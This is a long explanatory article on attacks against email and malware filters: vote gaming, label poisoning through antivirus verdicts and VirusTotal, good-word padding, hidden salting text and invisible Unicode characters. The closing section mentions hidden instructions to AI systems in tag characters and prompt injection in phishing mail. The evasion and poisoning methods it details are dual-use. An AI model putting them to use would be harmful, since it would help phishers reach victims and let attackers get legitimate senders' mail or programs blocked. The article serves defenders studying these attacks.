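Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that fake "not spam" votes could let spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. The spammer sends a campaign to hijacked accounts as well as to strangers. When the filter puts the hijacked accounts' copies in their spam folders, bots using those accounts mark them "not spam". The provider then records the spam as legitimate mail, and the sending address keeps a better reputation than it should have.

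A small number of fake votes can have a large effect because few honest users vote. Suppose a provider rates senders by votes alone, and a newly hijacked computer sends 20,000 messages, which 100 recipients report as spam. At that point, all the votes are against the sender. If 300 hijacked accounts then vote "not spam", the share against the sender falls to 25%, although those accounts are only 1.5% of the recipients. Honest "not spam" votes are especially scarce, since most people rarely open their spam folder. A provider that also counts its own filter's classifications, as Google did in 2007, would be harder to mislead.

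### Finding the hijacked accounts

Ramachandran and colleagues used four months of voting data from a company they describe in their abstract as "a large Web mail provider". Two of the four authors, Dasgupta and Weinberger, worked in Yahoo's research division in 2009, which makes Yahoo Mail a likely source of the data but does not prove it.

The group argued that existing detection methods could not find vote gaming. Many methods at the time looked for accounts that sent spam, for instance by linking accounts that logged in from the same IP addresses, but an account that only votes sends nothing. A hijacked account also has an ordinary history, because its real owner created it and may still be using it. Any single vote looks normal too, since people move legitimate mail out of the spam folder every day.

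The provider can see the pattern by comparing many accounts. Ramachandran based his thesis on the observation that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network. One of his earlier systems, SpamTracker, grouped senders by the domains they sent mail to. He also used clustering, the automatic grouping of similar items, against vote gaming.

Clustering accounts by their votes can work as follows:

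1. For each account, the provider lists the senders whose mail the account marked "not spam".
2. It measures how much any two lists overlap, for instance by dividing the number of senders on both lists by the number on either.
3. It groups accounts whose lists overlap far more than chance would explain.
4. It treats large groups as suspect and discounts their votes or investigates the accounts.

Two bots that each voted for 20 senders, 15 of them the same, share 15 of 25 distinct senders, an overlap of 0.6. Two ordinary users who each marked mail from three senders as not spam, with only a popular newsletter in common, share one of five, an overlap of 0.2. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the method has to avoid comparing most of them. It could, for example, compare only accounts that voted for at least one of the same senders. Ramachandran and colleagues described their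 method as scalable.

Their method detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They called it nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods. Those methods were designed to find bots that sent spam from webmail accounts, so their weaker results on accounts that voted "not spam" are unsurprising.

The harm to innocent users depends on what the 0.17% measures. If it is the share of flagged accounts that were innocent, the method wrongly flagged about 1,900 accounts. More often, a false positive rate is the share of all innocent accounts that a method flags, in which case a service with 100 million innocent accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Either number might be acceptable if the provider only ignored the accounts' votes, since the owners would notice nothing, but locking the accounts would be much more serious.

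Spammers could try to evade this kind of detection by spreading their votes across more senders, but each sender would then get fewer votes and less protection. An attacker with enough accounts could instead have each one vote only once, leaving the provider little to compare. The method therefore raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, but hijacked accounts were evidently plentiful.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

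Google has described similar attacks on Gmail. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He called the method model skewing because the attackers were trying to shift the boundary the filter had learned between good and bad mail.

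The effect is easiest to see in a filter that counts words, like SpamBayes. Suppose the filter has trained on a million spam messages and a million ham messages, and a word typical of one spammer's advertisements appears in 2,000 of the spam messages and 20 of the ham messages. The word's raw spam score is 0.99. If the spammer gets 5,000 more of these advertisements into the training data labeled "ham", the score falls to 0.29, even though the mislabeled messages make up only 0.25% of the enlarged training set.

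Gmail's filter was much harder to influence than this. Bursztein listed a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other, undisclosed techniques, but did not say how many of them learn from users' votes.

He also did not say how many accounts took part, how Google recognised the attempts or, most importantly, whether any of them worked. An "attempt" may have partly succeeded before Google stopped it. Google also had reason not to disclose the outcome, whatever it was. Bursztein advised defenders to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and announcing which attempts had failed would have helped attackers.

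Repeated attempts suggest that the spammers thought the method was worth the effort. They may have seen it work, or been unable to tell whether it did. The count of four covers only attempts that Google noticed, so it would omit a slower campaign hidden among ordinary votes.

A reviewer who reads an advertisement for counterfeit watches labelled "not spam" can see that the label is wrong. This check would not catch the SpamBayes attacks, in which the labels were correct. A large service receives far too many votes for reviewers to check them all, but clustering can help by directing them to groups of accounts that vote together.

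### False reports against legitimate senders

Attackers can also abuse the feedback button in the opposite way, by reporting a legitimate sender's mail as spam until the filter starts blocking it. Bursztein called this feedback weaponization and said Google had seen it in practice, but his examples came from outside email. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the score of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. He also showed a post from a criminal marketplace that discussed how to "use Google" to remove a competitor.

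Fan (2010), in *A Study of Attacks on Collaborative Spam Filter*, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, borrowed the terms "push attack" and "nuke attack" from research on product recommendations. In a push attack, hired accounts raise the rating of their client's product, and in a nuke attack they lower a rival's. Fan gave competition, revenge and the wish to cover one's tracks as motives, and added that someone might want to ruin a shared filter altogether, perhaps to sell users a different one. In his simulations with Bogofilter, collaborative filtering was vulnerable to false reports.

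Mail administrators had worried about malicious spam reports for years. In a 2009 discussion on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, Barry Shein suggested that services such as AOL ignore the spam button until two different customers had reported the same sender within an hour or a day. A contributor who signed as mike (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, objected that two office colleagues who held the public they served in contempt could easily supply both reports.

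False reports harm small senders most. Suppose a charity sends 10,000 messages and receives five honest complaints, while a retailer sends a million and receives 500. Both have a complaint rate of 0.05%. If an attacker adds 50 false complaints against each, the charity's rate rises to 0.55%, but the retailer's rises only to 0.055%. A filter that judged both rates by the same standard would block the charity because of the false complaints.

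Even treatment this unfair to one sender would barely change the filter's overall accuracy. If the provider handled a billion legitimate messages a day and blocked all 10,000 of the charity's messages, the filter's false positive rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points, but none of the charity's mail would reach that provider's users.

The unfairness can also spread to senders whom nobody reported, because a learned filter adjusts the weights of the words, language and mail software in the reported messages as well as storing the sender's name. If attackers target newsletters from one religious or political minority, for example, the filter may learn to treat similar mail as more likely to be spam.

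Human reviewers are less useful against fake spam reports than against fake "not spam" reports, because a newsletter may look respectable and still be honestly reported by someone who never subscribed to it.

### Limiting what each account can contribute

Bursztein's first of three defences against skewing is to sample the training data so that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies much of it. A provider can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each additional report from the same user less weight. Bursztein also warned against giving too much weight to the errors that users report.

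Either version would stop a spammer who reports thousands of messages from a few accounts. If a user's nth report had a weight of 1/n, 100 reports from one account would count as about 5.2 reports, but one report from each of 100 accounts would still count as 100. The accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found could supply 1.1 million labels a day by voting only once each. That would be a sizeable share of the training data at services like Yahoo Mail, which Attenberg and colleagues put at many millions of messages a day.

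Buying accounts was also cheap. In a talk at RIPE 64, a meeting of network operators, Google put the normal price of phone-verified Gmail accounts at $120 to $150 per thousand, which it considered high enough to make bulk spam unprofitable. But a vote may be worth more to a spammer than a sent message. At those prices, 100,000 accounts would have cost $12,000 to $15,000. Bursztein observed that limits on what each account or address may do had helped create the black market in accounts. A cap on votes would increase demand for them.

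According to Cloudmark's *White Papers*, the security company instead weighted each report by the reporter's reputation, which depended on how well that person had identified unwanted content in the past. This would give a newly bought account little influence, but it would be less effective against a hijacked account, because the attacker inherits the owner's good record. An attacker could also build a good record by correctly reporting obvious spam for a while.

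Attenberg and colleagues proposed letting each user's votes act mainly on that user's own mail. Their hybrid filter gave every word a shared weight and a personal weight for each recipient, and added the two when scoring a message. A user who wanted mail about a drug that spammers often advertised could get it without changing the filter for everyone else. Storing the personal weights separately would have taken hundreds of terabytes at Yahoo's scale, so the researchers mapped all the weights into a fixed number of slots and accepted that some weights would share a slot.

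They tested the filter on 3.2 million messages from 400,000 users, with each filter set to misclassify 1% of legitimate mail. With a table of about four million slots, the hybrid let through 30% less spam than a shared filter with a much larger table. Users who had labelled few or no messages also benefited once the table was large enough. The researchers thought this might be partly because spammers had already put false labels in the data and the personal weights had absorbed them.

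They also simulated malicious users. Using 75,419 messages from a 2007 TREC collection, they gave random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of the recipients. Both filters got worse, but with enough slots the hybrid clearly outperformed the shared filter.

However, random labels are a poor model of vote gaming. Attenberg and colleagues considered them a harder test than consistently false labels, because a personal filter could learn to reverse the votes of someone who always voted wrongly. But that reversal protects only the malicious user's own inbox, which the spammer does not care about. Random votes also partly cancel out because about half are right by chance, whereas a botnet's votes for one campaign are all "not spam".

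The researchers' training method adjusts the weights after each example, and a vote changes a word's shared weight as much as it changes the voter's personal weight for that word. If 1,000 accounts vote for the same advertisement, each personal weight moves once, but the shared weight can move up to 1,000 times. So personal weights would help much more with eccentric users and isolated troublemakers than with a coordinated campaign.

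### Testing a new version before release

Bursztein's second defence is to compare each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same mail. In a dark launch, both filters score the live mail but only the old filter's results take effect. A provider can also try the new filter on a fraction of its traffic, or run it on stored mail.

Comparing the new filter's decisions with its predecessor's should expose a large, sudden shift. Suppose the new filter would move 40,000 messages from the spam folder to the inbox, and 35,000 of them come from a dozen addresses. Staff can open some of the messages to see whether the change is an improvement. The comparison alone can't show this, because a filter that has correctly learned to accept a new shop's mail will also differ from its predecessor. If the provider instead judges the change by users' votes, the attacker's accounts can vote too.

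An attacker can also work slowly, casting a moderate number of fake votes every week. Each retraining might then move only part of a campaign across the threshold, so every version of the filter would look much like the previous one. Comparing the new filter with one from several months earlier would reveal the accumulated change, but mixed with months of ordinary drift. False reports against a small sender are even harder to notice, because they might change the verdict on only a few hundred messages. Kaspersky's engineers had the same trouble when their test samples contained no mail from the company under attack.

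The third defence is the golden set, which Bursztein described as a collection of curated attacks and normal content that represents what the system handles. The provider keeps the set apart from the training data and does not let users' votes change its labels, so fake votes cannot make the test easier to pass. If a filter trained on fake votes lets through known spam in the set, it fails the test and the provider keeps using the old version.

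The golden set would probably have stopped a crude attempt to make Gmail accept a familiar kind of spam. But Bursztein claimed only that it would detect a "significant regression", meaning a substantial loss of accuracy. A filter that blocked the charity in the earlier example could therefore still pass, unless the set included the charity's mail or something close to it.

The people who assemble the set therefore decide whose mail it protects. If they choose mostly English messages from banks, airlines and large shops, the test will barely detect when a filter gets worse for small organisations writing in other languages. Adding messages regularly can reduce this problem, but the new messages need trustworthy labels too. A provider that updated the set from users' reports without checking them would let attackers corrupt it.

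Testing before release also fails to protect parts of the system that change without a release. Ramachandran and colleagues described how vote gaming helps spammers' addresses keep sending. If a provider updates the reputation of those addresses continuously as votes arrive, spammers gain extra sending time before anyone tests a new classifier.

### Separating reports from penalties

To protect legitimate senders, Bursztein advised providers to check whether reports are authentic and then combine them with other signals before penalizing a sender. Under this rule, 50 false complaints would not block the charity if its mail passed sender authentication and it had a long record of sending mail that people read.

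A new sender has no such record, so the complaints would weigh more heavily. The other signals must also be independent of the complaints. If a classifier has already trained on the false reports, its low rating of the sender does not confirm them. Checking also takes time, and a phishing campaign may be over before the provider acts on honest reports. A provider could limit this problem by acting quickly on links that its own tests show to be malicious and more slowly on complaints about newsletters, where a wrong decision mainly hurts the sender.

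His other principle is that a provider should not assume that whoever benefits from fake feedback is behind it. Google had seen many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content to hide their own activity or to get an innocent person punished. In email, an attacker could use bots to vote "not spam" on a competitor's newsletter, hoping that the provider would detect the bots and penalise the competitor. The provider could avoid this by discarding the fake votes and judging the sender on the remaining evidence.

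## Labels taken from blocklists and antivirus engines

A provider that distrusts its users' votes can instead copy labels from blocklists, which list web addresses or servers that somebody has judged harmful, or from antivirus engines, which scan files for malware (software written to do harm). Many builders of security filters use VirusTotal, a website that passes a submitted file or web address to dozens of engines and lists their verdicts. It had 76 antivirus engines, according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025).

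There are too many web addresses for people to label by hand. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, counted about 5 million VirusTotal reports on web addresses a day. Checking that many addresses at one minute each would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day. They would also have to work quickly, because most harmful addresses stay online for only a few days or even hours.

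Labels copied from a blocklist or antivirus engine include its mistakes. An attacker who can cause such a mistake can put a false label into the training data of every filter whose owner copies from that source, without sending the owner any messages. VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, and some of its customers can download those files along with the verdicts.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on Android apps in *Trust Under Siege*. They added small malicious patterns to harmless apps so that antivirus engines labelled them as malware. Several learned malware detectors became useless when such apps made up 1% of their training data. The attack relied on the engines scanning a part of the app that the learned detectors ignored, so a detector that examined the whole app might have resisted it.

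### Poisoning through antivirus verdicts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, found a method that does not need that blind spot. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, short patterns of bytes known from earlier malware, whereas a learned detector combines many properties of the whole file. A tiny change can therefore add or remove a signature and reverse the engine's verdict while hardly changing the properties that the learned detector measures.

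If a builder collects the altered file with its new verdict, a nearly unchanged program enters the training data with the wrong label. The attacker also submits many slightly different copies. After retraining, the detector misjudges the original program, which the attacker never needs to alter. The attack can get malware accepted or a legitimate program blocked, and the group calls the second result defamation.

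The group worked with 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malware. Its targets were 30 malware programs and 30 legitimate ones that the detectors had classified correctly before the attack. It tested the attack on eight learned detectors, which differed in what they examined: byte statistics, raw bytes, file structure, instruction sequences, maps of how a program's parts call each other, or the file rendered as a picture. The group made the poisoned files without knowing anything specific to any of these detectors.

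Labels came from either Microsoft Defender alone or 13 engines combined. With the combined labels, a file counted as benign only if none of the 13 engines flagged it. The table gives the average share of targets that the eight retrained detectors misclassified.

| | Microsoft Defender | 13 engines combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5 poisoned files per target (0.004% of the training data) | 64.6% | 56.3% |
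| 25 per target (0.015%) | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 100 per target (0.060%) | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Detectors misled on at least 98% of targets, at 0.060% | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The 0.060% figure is the share of the training set poisoned for one target. The group poisoned the data for all 60 targets at once, which took 3.7% of the training set, but its single-target tests support the smaller figure. At 0.060%, all eight detectors accepted the WannaCry ransomware, and in a separate test all eight blocked the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

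Testing before release would probably have missed the poison. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.43% with clean training data and at least 97.28% in every poisoned setting. Yang and colleagues also tried six published defences, five of which discard the most suspicious training files. Even with these defences, detectors trained on labels from the 13 engines misjudged 82% to 87% of the targets.

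The experiment assumes that the victim collects the poisoned files, but a careful builder might not. A hundred near-copies of one program are easy to recognise as a group. The researchers recommend limiting the number or weight of similar files in a detector's training data, but they did not test this. The results for five files per target suggest that such a limit would help but would not be enough alone.

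Yang and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal. Thirty harmless programs that no engine had flagged before received an average of 26 malicious verdicts. Builders commonly treat about ten as enough to call a file malware, so this attack would have worked. For thirty malware programs, the average fell from 52 malicious verdicts to 29, still far too many for anyone to label them benign. The evidence that an attacker can use VirusTotal to get a rival's program blocked is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an attacker can use it to get malware accepted.

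### What may carry over to phishing

All eight detectors classify Windows programs, so the results apply most directly to the part of a mail filter that scans attachments. Yang and colleagues did not test web pages or message text, and they left open whether the attack works on Android or Linux programs.

The same kind of mismatch exists in mail, though. If a provider labels its training messages by checking their links against a blocklist, the labels depend only on the link addresses, while the filter learns from the wording, layout and headers. A phishing message whose link is not yet on the list is labeled as ham, and the filter learns that its wording is harmless. A newsletter that quotes a listed address is labeled as phishing. Unintentional delays and oversights in the list cause both errors, and an attacker could cause them on purpose.

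A provider can reduce the first error by waiting for the list to be updated before training on a message. Choo and colleagues found that the best engines for web addresses reached their highest accuracy about five days after an address first appeared on VirusTotal. But a provider that waits five days will train its filter on many phishing campaigns only after they have ended.

### Volunteer voting on PhishTank

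PhishTank, a public blocklist of phishing pages, gets its labels from volunteers. In its early years, anyone could register, submit a suspicious address, and vote on whether other people's submissions were phishing. The site hid the tally from users until they had voted, so that early votes would not sway later ones, and published a verdict once enough people had voted. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied about 200,000 addresses submitted between February and September 2007.

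Most verdicts seemed to be right. Users voted down only 3% of submissions, and Moore and Clayton found 42 verdicts that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of these, users had wrongly labelled a site as phishing, including ebay.com and the main addresses of two American banks. Twelve of the 42 votes had been unanimous. The number of errors was probably higher, because PhishTank kept no public record of reversals and mistakes that nobody disputed would not appear among them.

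The voters' mistakes were also correlated. Moore and Clayton identified 161 users who mostly took part in disputed votes, and these users had voted on the same addresses nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. The researchers thought it more likely that honest people had made the same mistakes than that they had colluded, but could not rule out collusion or one person using several accounts.

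Twenty-five moderators cast 74% of the votes. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than x votes fell roughly as (x/30)^−0.646, so about one in 20 of them cast more than 3,000. A cap on each person's votes could slow down a spammer's accounts at a webmail provider, but here it would have blocked further votes from the most useful volunteers.

Moore and Clayton expected that phishers might vote that their own pages were harmless, and that someone who wanted to discredit PhishTank might report legitimate sites and then vote that they were phishing. PhishTank gave more weight to users with accurate records, but 97% of submissions were phishing, so an attacker could build an excellent record by voting "phishing" every time. Banning everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would have removed 44% of submitters, most of whom had probably made only a mistake or two. Moore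 and Clayton concluded that if PhishTank suspected an attack, it might do best to count only the moderators' votes.

They described these attacks as possibilities and did not report finding one. PhishTank closed registration to new users in 2020 because of abuse, which may have included rigged votes. It still lists new submissions from existing users.

PhishTank's voting was also slow, taking 46 hours on average to reach a verdict, with a median of 15 hours. Employees at a commercial company checked each address an average of eight seconds after receiving it. They presumably had less time to consider doubtful cases, but Moore and Clayton could not compare the two lists' accuracy because the company's list omitted rejected reports.

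### Phishing labels from VirusTotal

PhishTank is also one of the sources that VirusTotal combines. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested the 68 sources that VirusTotal then used to check web addresses. They set up 36 phishing sites, half imitating PayPal and half imitating the US tax agency, the IRS. Only 15 sources flagged any of the sites, and the best flagged 26 of the 36.

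The sources were much worse at detecting pages that imitated the less common target, the IRS. More than ten flagged the PayPal pages during the first scan, but none flagged the IRS pages until the researchers had submitted those addresses directly to some vendors. A filter trained on these labels would learn to catch imitations of big brands and to treat imitations of less common targets as harmless.

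VirusTotal returned new results only after a second request to scan the same address, so a builder who asked only once got an outdated label. Most sources kept flagging the addresses after the researchers replaced the phishing pages with blank ones. In a small test with two sites for each version of a PayPal page, simple disguises cut the average number of malicious labels from 12.1 to 4.5 or 2, depending on the disguise, although the page looked the same to visitors.

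Peng and colleagues used new domains with long random names and no victims, and they acknowledged that vendors might do better on sites that had already deceived people. Their test is also small and old. A far larger study by Choo and colleagues covered 1.58 billion addresses between July 2019 and January 2022. Half of the engines detected none of the known phishing addresses in the study's reference collection, partly because many engines specialise in malware. The engines also changed their verdicts more often on phishing addresses than on addresses that spread malware.

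Later studies also found that these services miss phishing sites. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) collected addresses from phishing reports posted on Twitter, and 2,635 of them, or 7.4%, were real phishing sites that VirusTotal had missed. *PhishLang* (2024) found that PhishTank, the similar list OpenPhish, and the warning systems built by Google and Microsoft all initially missed many new phishing sites. Reporting the sites to them raised detection considerably, so blocklists, like mail providers, depend on people's willingness to report phishing.

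### Combining engines that make the same mistakes

Taking labels from several engines should cancel out their individual errors, but in 2019 most studies that used VirusTotal called an address malicious if a single engine flagged it, according to Peng and colleagues. That is risky because a few engines can cause most of the errors. In *DomainHarvester* (2024), more than 80% of the false positives examined were domains that no engine outside a group of three had flagged. A builder could avoid most of these errors by ignoring those three engines or by requiring another engine to flag the domain too.

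Agreement between engines is much weaker evidence that a label is correct if the engines copy each other. In Peng's test, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet flagged the same 26 sites and missed the same ten. This would be unlikely if the three worked separately, because the PayPal sites differed only in their random domain names, as did the IRS sites. Peng and colleagues suspected that some vendors copied each other's lists but did not prove it. Choo and colleagues found that 27% of the engines that detected phishing were highly correlated in what they flagged, compared with 5% of those that detected malware. CLEAN MX is known to submit many addresses to PhishTank and rely on its verdicts, so a single mistaken vote on PhishTank can count twice on VirusTotal.

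Requiring several engines to agree gives less protection against false labels when some of them copy the same list. Suppose ten engines each wrongly flag 5% of harmless pages, and a builder labels a page as phishing when at least three flag it. If the engines err independently, the builder mislabels about 1.2% of harmless pages. If three of the ten copy the same list, the builder mislabels about 5.4%, slightly more than the 5% from using one engine.

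Choo and colleagues therefore advised researchers to give correlated engines less weight, and to demand more agreement for phishing than for malware. But a higher threshold causes more real phishing pages to be labeled harmless in the training data. It is also hard to tell which engines deserve more weight. *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification* (2025) graded vendors by how many addresses they detected in a set that nine or more vendors had flagged, so a vendor that copied the others would score well.

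Deliberate errors are harder to cancel out by combining engines. Using 13 engines together reduced the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack only from 97.9% to 92.1%. On VirusTotal, twice as many engines as the group had studied flagged their altered harmless programs as malicious, possibly because vendors use similar signatures. An attacker may therefore need to target only some engines to fool others too.

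Yang and colleagues suggest that people or further tests examine files on which few engines agree, files close to the threshold, and files whose labels change suddenly. This would probably have caught the harmless programs on VirusTotal, because most engines there still passed them, but it would probably have missed the altered malware in the main experiment, which all 13 engines passed. A reviewer who did receive one of those altered files would need to analyse the program to overrule the engines, whereas reviewers can often settle a disputed phishing label by opening the page, if it is still online.

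## Hidden text and invisible characters in phishing mail

An attacker who cannot influence a filter's training data or labels can still change the message. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that the only two ways past a Bayesian filter were to add more innocent words or use fewer incriminating ones. Neither worried him much at the time, because his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Phishing campaigns in 2026 used both methods on a large scale and hid the changes from the recipient.

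### Why harmless words lower a score

In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular learned kind in the early 2000s, each word has a weight:

w = ln (share of spam containing the word / share of ham containing the word)

A word four times as common in spam as in ham has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4. A word 1.2 times as common in ham as in spam has a weight of about −0.18. The filter adds up the weights and compares the total with its threshold.

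Suppose the threshold is 2.0, and a fake loan offer contains four telltale words with weights of 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Its other words are neutral.

| Version of the message | Change in score | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 4.2 | blocked |
| With 15 words typical of ham | 15 × −0.18 = −2.7 | 1.5 | delivered |
| With two telltale words broken up so that the filter does not recognise them | −1.4 − 0.9 = −2.3 | 1.9 | delivered |
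| With 15 random words that lean slightly towards spam | 15 × 0.1 = +1.5 | 5.7 | blocked |

The added words work because the filter treats each word as separate evidence, so it can't detect that 15 of them have nothing to do with a loan. Some filters are harder to fool. SpamBayes, for example, ignored nearly neutral words, so the added words had to be strongly typical of legitimate mail.

### Guessing words and testing them

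The spammer has to find words with negative weights in someone else's filter. Graham-Cumming called an attack passive if the spammer adds words blindly, and active if the spammer learns which messages arrived. In his 2004 test, the passive attack got almost nothing delivered. For the active attack, he trained a second Bayesian program on the words in each test message and whether it had arrived, which in effect gave him a rough copy of the victim's filter.

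Results also depended on the filter. The added words that got Wittel and Wu's spam past SpamBayes did not work against another filter, CRM-114.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other, a maximum entropy filter, has the same form but chooses its weights jointly to fit the labels as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they attributed partly to wrong labels.

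| How the spammer chooses the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough | none |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 | 845 | none |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| By testing, taking the first helpful words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
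| By testing, searching for the most helpful words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. The second and third rows give the best result among four sources of English, and a spammer who couldn't test messages against the filter would not know which source to choose. With words taken from news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter.

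The active attacks started from a message that the filter only just blocked. Adding one word to it showed whether that word helped, since even a slightly helpful word would get the message into the inbox. When not under attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but its strongest words had much larger weights, so an attacker who found them needed very few.

Sending 60,000 test messages can be worthwhile if enough spam then gets through. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but said 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Attackers therefore gain the most from testing a filter that serves a large share of the world's mail. Pooling mail makes a filter harder to poison, but it also makes this kind of evasion more profitable.

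The only remedy the two researchers found effective was frequent retraining. Before retraining, padding spam with the words most helpful to spammers cut the amount that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 87% and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.9%. The researchers then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, including padded spam with correct labels, and gave them extra weight. After that, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the researchers tested the retrained filters against the old word lists. They assumed, "and hope[d]", that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

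They also considered detecting the padding, since a list of unrelated words is easy to recognise. They expected spammers to get round this by copying paragraphs from the internet that were rich in the right words, or by using a language model to write sentences containing them, and phishers now do both.

### Hiding the added text

Padding makes an offer look odd if the recipient can see it. Most marketing mail is written in HTML, the language of web pages, which separates a message's text from the instructions for displaying it. A sender can therefore hide text by making it too small to see, giving it the colour of the background, or placing it outside the visible area. Security companies call adding such text "salting". The idea is old, and Graham-Cumming (2003) included "Invisible Ink" in a list of spammers' tricks in a talk about what he had learned from reading spam.

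Bursztein recalled a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same part more than once, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled an earlier, unseen part with the names of many reputable domains. Bursztein did not report whether the mail got through.

A related trick relies on emails that contain both a plain-text and an HTML version of the same message. Mail programs generally display the HTML version. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) describes phishing mail with the lure and the link only in the HTML version and harmless boilerplate in the plain text, so a filter that analysed the plain text would find nothing wrong. Of the 386 phishing emails the study analysed manually, 59 (about 15%) hid substantial amounts of meaningful text, often copied from legitimate sources.

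That sample is small, but larger collections also suggest that hidden text is common. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) uses 2.9 million phishing emails from the reporting system of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry consortium. It describes invisible text as routine and removes it before the main analysis to study what victims see.

Cisco, which sells mail security, monitored the use of hidden text in email from March 2024 to July 2025. *Too salty to handle*, a report by its threat research group Talos, found that hidden content was far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. The comparison used only mail that customers had reclassified, so it sampled the filter's disputed verdicts rather than all mail. Hidden text can also affect filtering without directly targeting the spam score. One English phishing email contained hidden French words,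 and Microsoft's software recorded the message as French, so rules written for English mail might not have applied to it.

### The split words of a loan campaign

Graham's second method was to use fewer incriminating words. A phisher offering loans can hardly avoid the word "funding", but can put an invisible character in the middle of it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters with no width, some of which control how neighbouring letters join. The recipient still sees "funding", but a program searching for that exact sequence of letters misses it because the invisible character separates "fun" from "ding".

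For years, phishers have used invisible characters to get past email filters. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of attacks on commercial text-analysis services, identified 24 characters that could be used this way and cited a 2018 case in which phishers put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Office 365. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) described campaigns that used invisible characters to break up keywords in subject lines and message bodies.

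On 3 September 2026, Microsoft reported a much larger case. Its researchers had been searching for hidden instructions to AI systems, which some attackers write in "tag" characters, a little-used and mostly invisible part of Unicode. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million on 9 February. The researchers found no hidden instructions in the messages they examined. A single tag character split words such as "funding" in offers of business loans and credit lines.

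The campaign almost stopped at weekends. In its first weeks it sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each working day, peaking on 26 February. Weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80% by late March, and the use of tag characters dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the matching messages came from domains whose names were built from a small set of financial words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian".

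Microsoft thought the attackers were mainly targeting machine-learning filters, which often split text into familiar pieces before scoring it. Invisible characters inside a word like "funding" can break it into fragments that the filter may not have learned to associate with spam. The characters have no effect if the software deletes them before splitting the text.

The technique seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's customers. Microsoft reported flagging over 99% of the messages with layers that did not depend on the tag characters, including sender and link reputation and its learned classifiers. The remainder could be up to about 24,000 messages on the busiest day, and Microsoft did not report how many reached an inbox. The company also sells this protection, and its figure does not cover organisations that use other filters.

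The sender's choice of delivery service may have mattered more than the invisible characters. Most of the mail was sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform whose servers have a good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as messages without them, which doesn't explain why the platform relayed so many of these offers. According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, the security company Fortra had documented the wider campaign in September 2025, before the tag characters appeared, and the campaign continued after they disappeared. A filter that relied on the characters would have caught the campaign only during the three months they were in use.

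### Hidden newsletters and stories

Other phishers in 2026 used the first method, adding text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), published on 16 July, counted more than a million salted messages since April in a campaign that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. The hidden text consisted of random stories, conversation and project notes. The senders combined several ways of hiding it so that it would stay hidden even if a mail program or security tool undid one of them.

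Barracuda, which sells email security, counted only the messages it detected and gave no figure for those that got through. The company also argued that generative AI has made the method easier to use, because a phisher can generate a new, normal-sounding story for every message, and a filter that looks for copies of known text will find no matches.

Sublime Security, another vendor, published two examples in May in Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*. The first was a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that contained text from a real Adidas newsletter, shrunk until it was invisible. Bertiger and Wescott suggested that the attacker had chosen a newsletter that filters were known to accept. The second posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

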